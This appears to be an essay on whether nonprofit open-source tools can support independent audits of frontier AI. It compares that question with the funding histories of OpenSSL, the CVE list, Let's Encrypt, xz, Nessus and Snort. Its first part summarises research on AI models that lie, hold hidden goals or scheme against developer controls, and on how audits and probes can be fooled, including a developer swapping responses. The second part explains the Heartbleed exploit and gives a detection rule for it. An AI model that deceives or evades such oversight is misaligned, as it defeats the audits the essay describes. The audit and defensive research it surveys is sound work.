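# Can open-source tools built by nonprofits sustain independent scrutiny of frontier AI systems?

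## What outside examination of a frontier AI system requires

Outside examination of a frontier AI system is testing and checking by people who do not work for the company that built it. A frontier AI system is one of the most capable models of its time, together with the software through which it acts, such as the chat window, the tools it can call and the filters around it. Government institutes, universities, private firms and nonprofits all examine these systems. The nonprofits matter more than their size suggests because they write and give away some of the main software that examiners use. Whether this arrangement can last and let examiners check what matters inside an AI company depends on what an examination needs.

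The company that trains a model holds its training data, discarded versions and internal test results, employs the people who made the decisions, and sells the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer pursues capability, speed and market position while judging whether its own product is too risky to release, and how its safety team can come under pressure to narrow the tests or sign off early. These judgments can go wrong even when everyone is honest, since members of a close team also tend to keep their doubts to themselves. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, said in an interview with Kahn (2026), *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that the companies "kind of write their own rules."

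Outside examiners don't face those pressures, but they lack nearly everything else they need. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, a paper from the research institute GovAI, lists six requirements for outside scrutiny: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. Access differs from the other five because, for most frontier models, only the company can grant it.

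### Models, evaluations and audits

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model responds as its developer wants. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. The computer combines each message with the weights layer by layer, producing intermediate numbers called activations, which differ with every message. A transcript is the full record of one run: the messages, any reasoning the model wrote out before answering, and the actions it took, such as running code. Anyone can read a transcript, but examining weights and activations requires special software, and interpreting them is an open research problem.

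An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. To test whether a model deceives its users, an evaluation might run a thousand conversations in which the model has an incentive to lie and count the lies. An audit is an outside check of a company's claims, practices or compliance against a stated standard. If the company says that it tests every new model for deception and holds back any that lies too often, the auditor checks whether the tests took place, whether the tested model is the one customers now use, and whether anyone overrode the limit. Evaluations can serve as evidence in an audit, but even a flawless evaluation answers only some of the auditor's questions.

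Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the usual mistake of treating a finding about one part as a finding about the whole. For example, someone might conclude that a company's AI systems are honest because its public chatbot is, when the company also runs an internal model with far wider permissions that no outsider has ever tested.

### Levels of access

Examiners need to define "deception" before they can test for it. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, looks for knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false. Belief is hard to establish, so the paper accepts any of three kinds of evidence: the conversation plainly states the true fact, the model gives the true answer once the examiner removes whatever pushed it towards the false one, or the model's training must have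 taught it the fact.

An examiner needs only the public interface to compare a model's answers with and without a motive to lie. This is called black-box access, because the examiner sends inputs and reads outputs without seeing inside the model. Such tests are inexpensive and other people can repeat them, but nobody can try every input, so the results depend heavily on the prompts the examiner chooses. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the filters on a commercial product can hide what the model can do, and that query limits may leave too few samples for sound statistics.

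An interface without the safety filters removes some of that fog. Companies sometimes also lend evaluators a "helpful-only" version, which has not had the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Say a user announces a harmful purpose, asks a technical question, and the ordinary model replies that it does not know. That could be ignorance or a lie. If the helpful-only version answers correctly, the knowledge was probably there all along. (Only probably, since the two versions have different weights.)

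Outside examiners also need the raw reasoning that many models write before they reply, which companies may withhold from customers. An explicit plan in that reasoning to mislead the user is about as direct as evidence of deception gets. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence of honesty, because a model can arrive at a false answer without writing down why.

Training checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training, show when a tendency appeared. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scores well. As that stage went on, models could come to favour the grader's preferences over the user's instructions. This is important for investigating deception because if a grader rewards confident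 answers whether or not they are true, training may be teaching the model to state falsehoods, and a test of the finished model would not reveal that cause.

Charnock and colleagues class all the access described so far as black-box, because the examiner only sends and reads text. Brundage and colleagues put raw reasoning in a middle category, grey-box access. Because the labels are not settled, readers learn little from a report that uses "black-box" without listing what the examiner received. Both definitions of grey-box access include the probabilities that the model assigned to each word. Charnock and colleagues also include some activations and permission to train the model further on the examiner's own data. Such training can bring out behaviour that prompting misses. Grey-box access also increases the risk to the company, since an outsider can work out parts of a model's design from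 the word probabilities alone.

White-box access means being able to inspect or change a model's weights and activations. The standard way to look for lies with this access is to train a probe, a small classifier, on the activations from replies already labelled as lies or honest. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much the extra access improves detection. They trained probes for four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), varying the amount of internal information and the number of transcripts. The score is the probability that a probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the reply text alone, the best scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model. Adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised scores by 0.13 on average,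 and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes trained on 100 transcripts with only the layer closest to the output scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for probes trained on 3,000 transcripts without it.

The text-only probes were crude, though. They used little more than scrambled word counts, and a person or a good language model reading the same replies might do better. A more serious problem appeared when Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of lie that were missing from the training examples. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, where a model changes its answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance, and more access to the internals tended to make the results worse. The training lies all came from models instructed to deceive, so the probes may partly have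 learned to detect the instruction.

Some lies can't be detected from the text alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues built two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, though one of them has it. The denials are identical and the reasoning is left out, so a reader of the transcripts could not tell which model was lying. A probe on the activations caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Other researchers had earlier tried probes on hidden goals and failed. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a more elaborate probe and far more varied training material, some 163,000 transcripts, which suggests that narrow training data partly explains the collapse in Goyal and colleagues' scores. Both experiments used open-weight models, and in the hidden-goal test researchers had planted the goal. Neither experiment shows how well a probe would catch a lie that arose in a frontier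 model without being planted.

A company holds the evidence about what its model learned in training, in its records and its employees' knowledge. In an auditing game cited by Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team with access only through an interface did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the game does not show that the weights alone would have been enough.

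Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) makes the dependence on internal records plain. Scheming, in its definition, is the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend, and a developer should be able to make four claims about it:

- training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' controls;
- strong tests found no tendency to do so;
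- the model never tried it while the company was using it internally;
- reasoning about it would not go unnoticed.

An examiner can test the claim about tendencies through an interface. Testing the others requires training records, internal logs and a look at the company's own monitoring. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, therefore propose that outsiders work inside the company, with access to its systems, documents and staff comparable to that of employees who do similar risk work. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power and banking. Companies worry about trade secrets and about what an embedded examiner might come across, and they do not always give the access they promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot OpenAI announced in November 2026 looked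 much narrower than the "employee level" access its chief executive had pledged.

An examiner also needs enough time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had less than a week.

An examiner does not always need more access. Goyal and colleagues also had probes estimate how differently small classifiers treated two groups of people, and extra queries and larger probes helped far more than access to the classifiers' internals. This makes sense because the gap is a difference in outputs. An outsider with a public interface and a decent budget can do much useful work on such questions.

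### How much an audit can promise

An auditor has to consider that the company, as well as the model, may be deceptive. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence a sceptical outsider can place in the result. Their cost figures are, as they say, loose guesses.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
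| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; interface to several versions, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records, interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
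| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

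At AAL-1 the auditor largely accepts the company's statements. An auditor testing for deception at this level could report that three weeks of testing found no sign of lying, but not whether the company had hidden a worse version of the model. At AAL-2 the auditor would also rerun some of the company's own deception tests and check that the model under test matches the one on sale. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

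Goyal and colleagues illustrate on a small scale why the lower levels depend on trusting the developer. They simulated a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Probes that used only the final yes-or-no answers could not distinguish the swapped responses from the real ones, no matter how many queries they had. Internal information helped moderately, though the experiment used tiny classifiers.

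### What a free licence and nonprofit status supply

An open-source licence is the copyright holder's standing permission for anyone to run the software for any purpose, read its source code, change it, and pass on copies. Some licences require changed copies to carry the same terms, while others require little more than a credit. Outside critics can therefore see exactly how a test scores a model and rerun the test themselves. If the owner abandons the project or takes it in a direction its users dislike, the users can fork it, which means continuing it independently from a copy.

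The licence gives only permission; it doesn't provide money or oblige anyone to fix bugs. A tool stays useful only while it has maintainers, the people who keep it working and decide what goes into it, and a fork needs its own maintainers. A licence for a testing tool also doesn't give access to anyone's model. FAR.AI has published the data behind its lie-detecting probes, so in principle anyone can train one. To use it on a closed frontier model, they would still need the model's activations, which the company holds.

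Nonprofit status is easy to overrate, since US tax law does not forbid a nonprofit from taking an AI company's money. An organisation under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may also charge fees, sign contracts, pay reasonable salaries and save a surplus for later work. It generally pays no federal income tax, except on business unrelated to its purpose, and donors can usually deduct their gifts. It may not pass its earnings to insiders or support candidates for office, and it can lobby only within limits. It cannot sell shares, so it has to grow on donations, grants, fees and loans.

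Independence from the companies therefore depends on each group's rules, which differ. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents and studies whether their developers could lose control of them, is funded mainly by donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, but the companies do give it large amounts of free model usage. AVERI, the nonprofit think tank that Brundage founded, promotes audits but does not conduct them. According to Kahn, it has accepted donations from current and former non-executive staff of frontier companies. AVERI was seeking $13 million to pay 14 people for two years. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, that amount might pay for one or two ongoing AAL-3 audits over the same period.

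Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for interpreting AI behaviour, and Meridian Labs is a nonprofit that works on Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations. Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, is a venture-backed company. Apollo Research describes itself as an evaluation organisation focused on deceptive AI (Apollo Research, 2024), but it now also markets a monitoring product called Watcher, which puts it closer to the companies than to the nonprofits. Nonprofit status has not determined which organisations get inside access. OpenAI's four outside assessors include METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

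Four questions are worth asking about any such tool or group. Who maintains the tool, and what happens when they stop? What can it access: the model's replies, its reasoning, its activations, or the company's own records? Who pays the people who use it, and could that funder accept an unwelcome finding? What can its developers safely publish, given that a program for finding a model's weaknesses is just as useful to someone who wants to exploit them?

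## OpenSSL, the CVE list and Let's Encrypt: who paid for shared security infrastructure

Computer security has relied on free, shared tools for decades, so there is already a record of who pays for them. OpenSSL is a software library that encrypts internet traffic. The CVE list gives each publicly known software flaw a number, and Let's Encrypt issues the certificates that websites need for secure connections. Almost everyone who uses the internet depends on all three, and nobody has to pay for them. Most companies that relied on OpenSSL paid nothing until it failed. One US government agency pays for the CVE list, and dozens of sponsors fund Let's Encrypt.

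### OpenSSL and the Heartbleed bug

Browsers and secure websites use a protocol called TLS to agree on keys and encrypt what they send each other. TLS code is hard to get right, so most programmers use an existing library. Popular web servers such as Apache and Nginx use OpenSSL, which dates from 1998.

In March 2012 OpenSSL released a version with a feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that the other is still there. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) explains that a heartbeat request contains one byte for the message type, two bytes for the payload's stated length, the payload itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding. The receiving computer sends the payload back.

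Suppose the payload is the five-byte word "hello". A normal request states a length of 5 and is 1 + 2 + 5 + 16 = 24 bytes long. An attacker sends the same 24 bytes but states a length of 20,000. The faulty code never compared the stated length with the actual size of the message, so it copied 20,000 bytes out of memory, starting at the "h". The first 21 bytes were the attacker's own word and padding, and the other 19,979 were whatever the server had stored next to them. The two-byte length field limited each request to about 64 kilobytes, but an attacker could send any number of requests.

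The fix took a few lines, which can still be read in *Add heartbeat extension bounds check* from BoringSSL, Google's fork of OpenSSL. The corrected code computes 1 + 2 + the stated length + 16 and silently drops the message if the total is larger than the number of bytes received. In the example, 20,019 is larger than 24, so the attacker gets no reply.

Neel Mehta of Google found the bug in March 2014, and engineers at the security firm Codenomicon found it independently about two weeks later. According to their page *The Heartbleed Bug*, the Codenomicon engineers attacked their own servers and obtained secret keys, passwords and emails without leaving a trace in the logs. OpenSSL (2014) announced the flaw and the fix on 7 April. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that between 24% and 55% of the secure sites among the web's million most popular were vulnerable at first, including at least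 44 of the top 100. They found no sign of attacks before the announcement in traffic recorded at four sites, but attempts began within a day of it and eventually came from almost 700 sources. Sites also needed new keys and certificates, because a stolen key still worked after the fix was installed. Of the sites that were still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those that did kept the old key.

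Steve Marquess, who raised money for OpenSSL, described its finances in an essay that Zeus News reprinted. The OpenSSL Software Foundation typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. That figure became famous, and ACM Queue calculated that it would buy roughly 20 hours a year of a good programmer's time to work on more than half a million lines of code. The figure is a little misleading because the foundation also sold consulting at $250 an hour, though it had never taken in more than $1 million in a year.

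OpenSSL's customers paid for new features or for certification under FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptography, but almost never for reviewing or tidying up old code. Marquess thought certification arguably made the code worse. Only one developer, Stephen Henson, had no other job, and work on about $100,000 of signed contracts hadn't started because nobody qualified had time to do it. In the week after Heartbleed, about 200 people donated a total of about $9,000, most of them giving $5 or $10. Marquess wanted at least six full-time developers, and thought the companies and governments that used OpenSSL should pay for them.

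Six developers might still have missed the bug, for reasons Marquess himself gives. The programmer who made the mistake had co-written the heartbeat specification, the OpenSSL team had reviewed the code, and companies and security researchers with far bigger budgets also missed it for two years. More reviewers would have improved the odds, but that doesn't prove a lack of funding caused Heartbleed. The bug is better evidence that very large organisations depended on code without checking whether anyone was being paid to maintain it.

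### What companies paid afterwards

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII) 17 days after the Heartbleed advisory. The foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response* lists 12 companies as founding backers, including Amazon Web Services, Facebook, Google, Intel and Microsoft. Jim Zemlin, the foundation's executive director, told eWEEK that it had asked each company for $100,000 a year for three years. By the following year, more companies had joined and commitments had reached roughly $5.5 million over three years (eWEEK, 2015), or less than $2 million a year to cover all the neglected projects the initiative might find.

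According to OpenSSL (2023), the initiative paid two people to work on the library full time for three years and funded a security audit. It also brought the OpenSSL team together for the team's first meeting in 15 years, according to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*. In June 2015, the initiative gave nearly $500,000 to three more projects (Linux Foundation, 2015).

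OpenSSL's developers were grateful for the money but rightly regarded it as a stopgap. They next tried corporate sponsorship. In 2023 they had eight paying sponsors, whose money covered equipment but wasn't steady enough to hire anyone. Support contracts worked much better. By then about 70 customers were paying, some for help with versions that the project no longer updated for everyone else, others for the right to put their own name on OpenSSL's FIPS certificate. That income paid eight people full time. The OpenSSL Corporation (2026) reports that its staff has since grown to 21 and that all of its 2025 revenue came from support contracts.

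OpenSSL now has three times the staff that Marquess asked for, and charity pays for none of it. Customers do influence how the staff spend their time, since somebody has to maintain the old versions and handle the certificates. But Marquess noted in 2014 that support contracts did more general good than other paid work, because the developers would anyway have fixed most of the problems customers reported, and everyone got the fix. A nonprofit with a testing tool could copy this model if its users need help urgently enough to pay for it. The model is an awkward fit for independent scrutiny, though, because the users with the most money to spend on AI testing tools are often the AI companies themselves.

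The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), also part of the Linux Foundation, later replaced the CII. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, to be managed by OpenSSF and a sister project, Alpha-Omega (Linux Foundation, 2026). This round alone is more than twice what the CII had raised by 2015. According to AWS, the grants came at this time because AI models have become so good at finding flaws that maintainers face a surge of reports. The month before, Anthropic had said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found and validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. AI companies are therefore paying maintainers to cope partly with the output of the companies' own products, in software that the companies also use. The companies' interests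 mostly coincide with the maintainers' here, but much less with those of outsiders who want money to examine the companies' own models.

### The xz backdoor

A project can fail its users for reasons other than lack of money. For years, Lasse Collin alone maintained XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Masters writes in *The X to Z of exploit* that Collin was, by his own admission, going through a hard time, with contributions piling up and releases slipping. A newcomer using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful work. Other accounts, which OSnews describes as seemingly fake, aggressively pressed Collin to accept a second maintainer.

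Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* shows that by 30 December 2022 Collin had let Jia Tan add code to the project directly. Collin made his last release the following January, and Jia Tan made the next one in March. Two days later, Jia Tan changed the settings of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically hunts for bugs, so that its reports on xz went to Jia Tan. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which Jia Tan built and signed, contained a backdoor that could compromise SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. More accounts then appeared and urged the major Linux distributions to adopt the new versions.

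Andres Freund, a software developer, investigated why SSH logins were taking slightly longer than they should and found a backdoor that nobody's procedures had caught. He reported it on 29 March 2024 in a mailing-list thread titled *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*.

The attacker gained control by offering an exhausted volunteer the help he most needed. Paying Collin, or a colleague vetted by an established employer, would have made the offer less tempting. But money alone would not have protected the project, because it could have hired Jia Tan, who appeared to be an excellent candidate. Someone else has to check each maintainer's work, which requires at least two people with time to spare. Software for testing AI models needs the same precaution, since evaluators may run it with access that an AI company has given them.

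### The CVE list and its one payer

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list is meant to give each flaw one official number. A company that scans its computers for flaws, the vendor that sells the scanner and the agency that sends out warnings can only work together if they can tell that they mean the same flaw. Heartbleed was given two numbers because two teams had found it separately. Its official number is CVE-2014-0160, and Codenomicon had to ask people not to use the one it had been given, CVE-2014-0346.

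MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical work for the US government, runs the CVE list under a contract with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. In a letter to the CVE board that leaked on 15 April 2025, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum warned that the contract would run out the next day. He expected a lapse to harm national vulnerability databases, security products, the teams that respond to attacks, and critical infrastructure. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity (*Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025) that existing entries would stay online but that it would add no new ones after 16 April.

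The alarm was immediate, and late that night CISA extended the contract, as Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported. The extension was for 11 months, according to HSToday's *CISA Extends CVE Program Contract With MITRE for 11 Months, Avoiding Disruption*. The contract already gave CISA an option to extend, which CPO Magazine notes it could use without MITRE's agreement, but CISA didn't use it until the last evening.

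Accounts differ on why the CVE contract was not renewed sooner. KrebsOnSecurity linked the episode to the deep cuts that the Trump administration was making to CISA's budget and staff. Matt Hartman, then a senior CISA official, replied that there had been no funding problem, only "a contract administration issue". CPO Magazine reported that Nick Andersen, who took over the agency's cybersecurity work later in 2025, called it a "workflow issue". Both explanations can be true, since an agency that is losing staff will make more paperwork mistakes. The difference matters little to people who rely on the list, because with only one funder, a late signature can stop the work just as a budget cut would.

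The day after the letter leaked, some members of the CVE board launched an alternative they had already prepared, the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit that proposed to take over the programme and fund it from public and private sources. Energy Central's *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying*, a commentary sympathetic to the foundation, put the MITRE contract at $40 million and claimed that the foundation had lined up more than enough money to replace it. It also described CISA as campaigning hard to keep control. Nobody has been able to test the claim about the money, because CISA never gave up the programme.

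The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, prepared for another lapse in a different way, by launching its own vulnerability database. Some private firms reserved blocks of CVE numbers so that they could keep assigning them if MITRE stopped. A second database protects Europe against losing the information, but it is less good at replacing the shared numbering. If two lists number flaws independently, everyone has to deal with thousands of flaws that have two numbers, as Heartbleed did.

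The extension was due to end in March 2026. At a meeting on 21 January, the CVE board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to minutes quoted by CSO. In March, Brumfield reported in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and removed the expiry date that caused the panic. Brumfield's sources said the programme appeared to have moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. The funding is much safer than it was in April 2025, but it still comes from one agency, under a contract that even board members found opaque.

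### Let's Encrypt and its many sponsors

A certificate is a small file that links a website's name to its encryption key. Browsers accept it only if an organisation they trust, called a certificate authority, has signed it. For a long time site owners usually had to buy certificates and install them by hand, and many didn't bother. Let's Encrypt, which issued its first certificate in 2015, made them free and automated the process. Software on the website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt sends back a random code, which the software puts at an agreed place on the site. If Let's Encrypt finds the code there, it has evidence that the applicant controls the site, and it issues the certificate. The software also renews the certificate before it expires. This procedure is now an open internet standard, as APNIC's *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026) recounts, so other certificate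 authorities can use it too.

The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a 501(c)(3) nonprofit in California, runs Let's Encrypt. According to ISRG's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), the number of websites it serves grew from 492 million to 762 million in one year, and on some days it issues ten million certificates. The report lists 25 staff, only slightly more than OpenSSL employs, and 15 of them are engineers.

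The group's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Internet Security Research Group*, show that it spent $7.9 million in 2024, or about 1.6 cents for each of the 492 million websites. The certificates themselves cost less, because only about half of ISRG's spending in 2025 went to Let's Encrypt. Much of the rest paid for Divvi Up, a system for collecting usage statistics without identifying anyone, and Prossimo, which rewrites important internet software in programming languages that block whole classes of memory errors. Prossimo produced Rustls, a TLS library that ISRG hopes will replace OpenSSL in many places. Where OpenSSL read past the end of a message in 2014, a program written in Rustls's language would normally stop.

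In the first ten months of 2025, sponsorships brought in 40% of ISRG's revenue, grants 24%, other contributions 23% and Divvi Up 9%. Interest and dividends made up the rest. Its early backers were mostly technology companies, and ISRG's *Public benefit Internet infrastructure is not a "one-and-done" project* lists Akamai, Cisco, Google, Meta, Mozilla and OVHcloud among them. By the time of that post, more than 80 organisations and thousands of individuals were contributing, along with grant-makers such as the Ford Foundation and the Gates Foundation. The largest sponsors have mattered a good deal, since an early price list, Let's Encrypt's *Become a Sponsor*, set the platinum tier at $350,000 a year when ISRG's whole income was a few million dollars. Governments now contribute too. In 2026 Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency gave €1 million to prepare Let's Encrypt for quantum computers, which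 could break today's encryption.

ISRG's income was uneven even with many sponsors. In January 2023, Let's Encrypt's *Thank you to our 2023 renewing sponsors* (2023) reported that about 80% of sponsors renew each year and that 70 of them had already provided close to 60% of the year's budget. Even so, ISRG's revenue fell from $8.1 million in 2022 to $5.2 million in 2023, and it spent $2.7 million more than it took in that year. Some of this may be due to timing, since a nonprofit can book a multi-year grant in the year the donor promises it. From 2022 through 2024, ISRG took in about $565,000 more than it spent. But it needed savings to cover the 2023 deficit, and its net assets at the end of 2024 would have covered less than eight months of spending.

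### Whether governance or low cost kept Let's Encrypt going

ISRG's board is not especially independent of its funders. Four of the ten directors in the 2025 report work at early sponsors, one each at Cisco, OVHcloud, Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. A fifth works at Amazon Web Services. The chair and two other directors have no listed affiliation.

This arrangement may have done little harm because a sponsor has little to gain by interfering. Let's Encrypt checks whether the random code is on the website, and a director from Cisco could not easily ask for a more favourable result. The outside pressure that changes Let's Encrypt's work comes through the rules for certificates that browsers trust. Those rules will cut the maximum life of a certificate to 47 days by 2029, and browser makers' requirements are also forcing Let's Encrypt to drop one type of certificate use in 2026.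 Google and Mozilla, which make browsers, would have this power even if they had never given ISRG money.

Automation explains more, because it kept Let's Encrypt's costs low enough that no sponsor had to cover them alone and the project could survive losing one. ISRG has also kept looking for services to drop. In 2025 it ended its reminder emails and closed a service that answered over four billion queries a day about whether certificates were still valid. It did both mainly to protect privacy, though ending the emails also saved money.

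However, low costs don't bring in money by themselves. Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL cost less to run than Let's Encrypt ever has since its launch and was almost as widely used, but its users gave it $2,000 a year. Part of the difference is that four of ISRG's 25 staff work on fundraising, which takes about 12% of its spending, whereas Marquess was trying to raise money for OpenSSL alongside all his other work. It also helps that a hosting company that sponsors Let's Encrypt gets free certificates for its customers and a logo on a page that its competitors read.

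Outside testing of AI models has only some of these advantages. A nonprofit can automate a test and give the software away at little cost per user. But people still have to devise new tests for each generation of models, interpret the results, and argue with the company about them, and this work doesn't get much cheaper as more people download the tool.

### Payers, control and how soon users notice

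The CVE list came within hours of stopping because one agency had not signed a form, whereas ISRG kept issuing certificates despite losing more than a third of its revenue in 2023. This is a strong argument for having many funders, but having many potential funders is no protection. Thousands of organisations could have paid for OpenSSL in 2014, and each could leave it to the others. OpenSSL's income became reliable only when it had something to sell that companies could not get for free.

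Funders have had different degrees of control. CISA kept the CVE programme under its sponsorship when some of the programme's board wanted to leave. OpenSSL's customers can direct some of the staff's time, and ISRG's sponsors can sit on its board. Neither OpenSSL's work nor ISRG's consists of judging the people who pay for it. The CVE list comes closer to that, because it records flaws in companies' products. Private funding of the kind the CVE Foundation proposed would probably have meant taking money from some of those companies, whereas CISA, for all its faults as a funder, doesn't sell software. Organisations that evaluate AI models have the same problem to a greater degree, because a handful of companies build the models and have most of the money.

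Users also notice some failures much sooner than others. If Let's Encrypt stopped tomorrow, browsers would begin warning visitors away from the first sites in about a month, because its standard certificates last 90 days and most servers renew them after about 60. Many sites could switch to another free authority. Google's is the second largest, according to TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026), though it issues only a quarter as many certificates as Let's Encrypt. Security teams would have noticed within days if new CVE numbers had stopped, and that prospect was enough to get the CVE contract extended overnight. But websites kept loading normally for the two years when nobody was reviewing OpenSSL's code.

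Test software for AI models is more like OpenSSL in this respect. If its maintainers leave or run out of money, it will keep producing scores for some time, and a score from a test that no longer measures anything useful looks much the same as any other.

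## Nessus and Snort: open-source tools whose owners closed or sold them

Nessus and Snort both appeared in 1998 as free security tools, each started by one programmer. Unlike OpenSSL, both soon had companies paying for their development. Tenable, the company behind Nessus, stopped publishing the source code of new versions in 2005. Sourcefire, the company behind Snort, kept the code open but charged for prompt access to the detection rules that made it useful. Cisco bought Sourcefire in 2013 for about $2.7 billion.

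### What the two tools do

Nessus scans the machines on a network for known flaws. It finds the ports (numbered channels) on which a machine accepts connections, identifies the program listening on each, and runs small scripts called plugins that check for particular flaws. Some plugins send the program a message and examine the reply, while others log in to see which security updates are missing. Renaud Deraison, who created Nessus, recalls in Tenable's *Nessus turns 10!* that one plugin identified programs by sending the word "HELP" to every open port. A user then reported that an office printer had printed several pages containing only that word.

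Snort compares the traffic on a network with a list of written rules and raises an alarm when something matches. A simple rule against the Heartbleed attack might look like this:

```
alert tcp any any -> any 443 (msg:"Possible Heartbleed request";
  content:"|18 03 02|"; depth:3; byte_test:2,>,1000,6; sid:1000001;)
```

The part before the bracket tells Snort to raise an alert about TCP traffic, the ordinary kind on the web, from any address and port to port 443, which secure websites normally use, on any machine. `msg` is the text of the alert, and `sid` is the rule's identification number. The `content` and `depth` conditions require the first three bytes to be 18 03 02 in hexadecimal, which mark a heartbeat message in version 1.1 of TLS. The `byte_test` condition skips six bytes and checks that the next two, which hold the payload's stated length, form a number greater than 1,000. A request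 that gives the length of the word "hello" as 20,000 bytes therefore triggers the alert, while one that correctly gives it as 5 does not.

This rule would miss the same attack in another version of TLS or on another port. It would also give false alarms when a heartbeat is encrypted, because the bytes it reads are then scrambled. Someone has to find and fix such problems, then test the result. Almost nobody could have written the rule before OpenSSL announced the flaw in April 2014, so a copy of Snort with rules from the month before would have missed the attack. Nessus depends on new plugins in the same way. Each tool consists of an engine and a set of rules or checks that somebody must keep adding to, and the two parts can have different owners, licences and prices.

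### Why Tenable closed Nessus

Deraison was 18 when he released Nessus with 50 plugins. He later founded Tenable with Ron Gula and Jack Huffard, in 2003 by his own account, though *Nessus security tool closes its source* (LeMay, 2005) gives the year as 2002. Tenable let him work on Nessus full time without worrying about rent.

Tenable began by charging for immediate access to new plugins. From late 2004, non-subscribers had to wait seven days for them, as Gula explained in NewsForge's *Nessus 3.0 to abandon GPL licensing*. In February 2005, Tenable restricted the plugins further and required consultants to fax in a request before using Nessus on a job, according to *Nessus closes source => How to help open source projects* by Fyodor (2005), who wrote Nmap, another popular network scanner.

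On 5 October 2005 Deraison announced that Nessus 3 would be free of charge but would not be released under the GNU General Public License (GPL). The GPL requires anyone who distributes a changed copy of a program to supply the source code on the same terms. Users would be able to run Nessus 3 but not inspect, change or pass it on. Nessus 2 would stay under the GPL and continue to receive bug fixes.

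Deraison complained that other companies were selling or renting appliances with Nessus inside. He called this a loophole in the GPL, although every open-source licence allows people to sell copies. He also wrote that "virtually nobody" had helped improve the engine in six years. Gula added that many people in large organisations could not use open-source software at work. Deraison said in Slashdot's *Nessus Closes Source* (2005) that Tenable was "good money-wise" but annoyed with competitors who repackaged its product.

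Some users replied that outsiders had put their effort into plugins, and one accused Tenable of turning away free plugins that would compete with its paid feed. A Tenable employee who had written plugins as a volunteer denied this. Deraison was roughly right about the engine. His own history credits few others with major work on the scanner. Michel Arboi added support for encrypted connections and led a rewrite of the plugin language, and Nicolas Pouvesle contributed code for logging in to remote machines.

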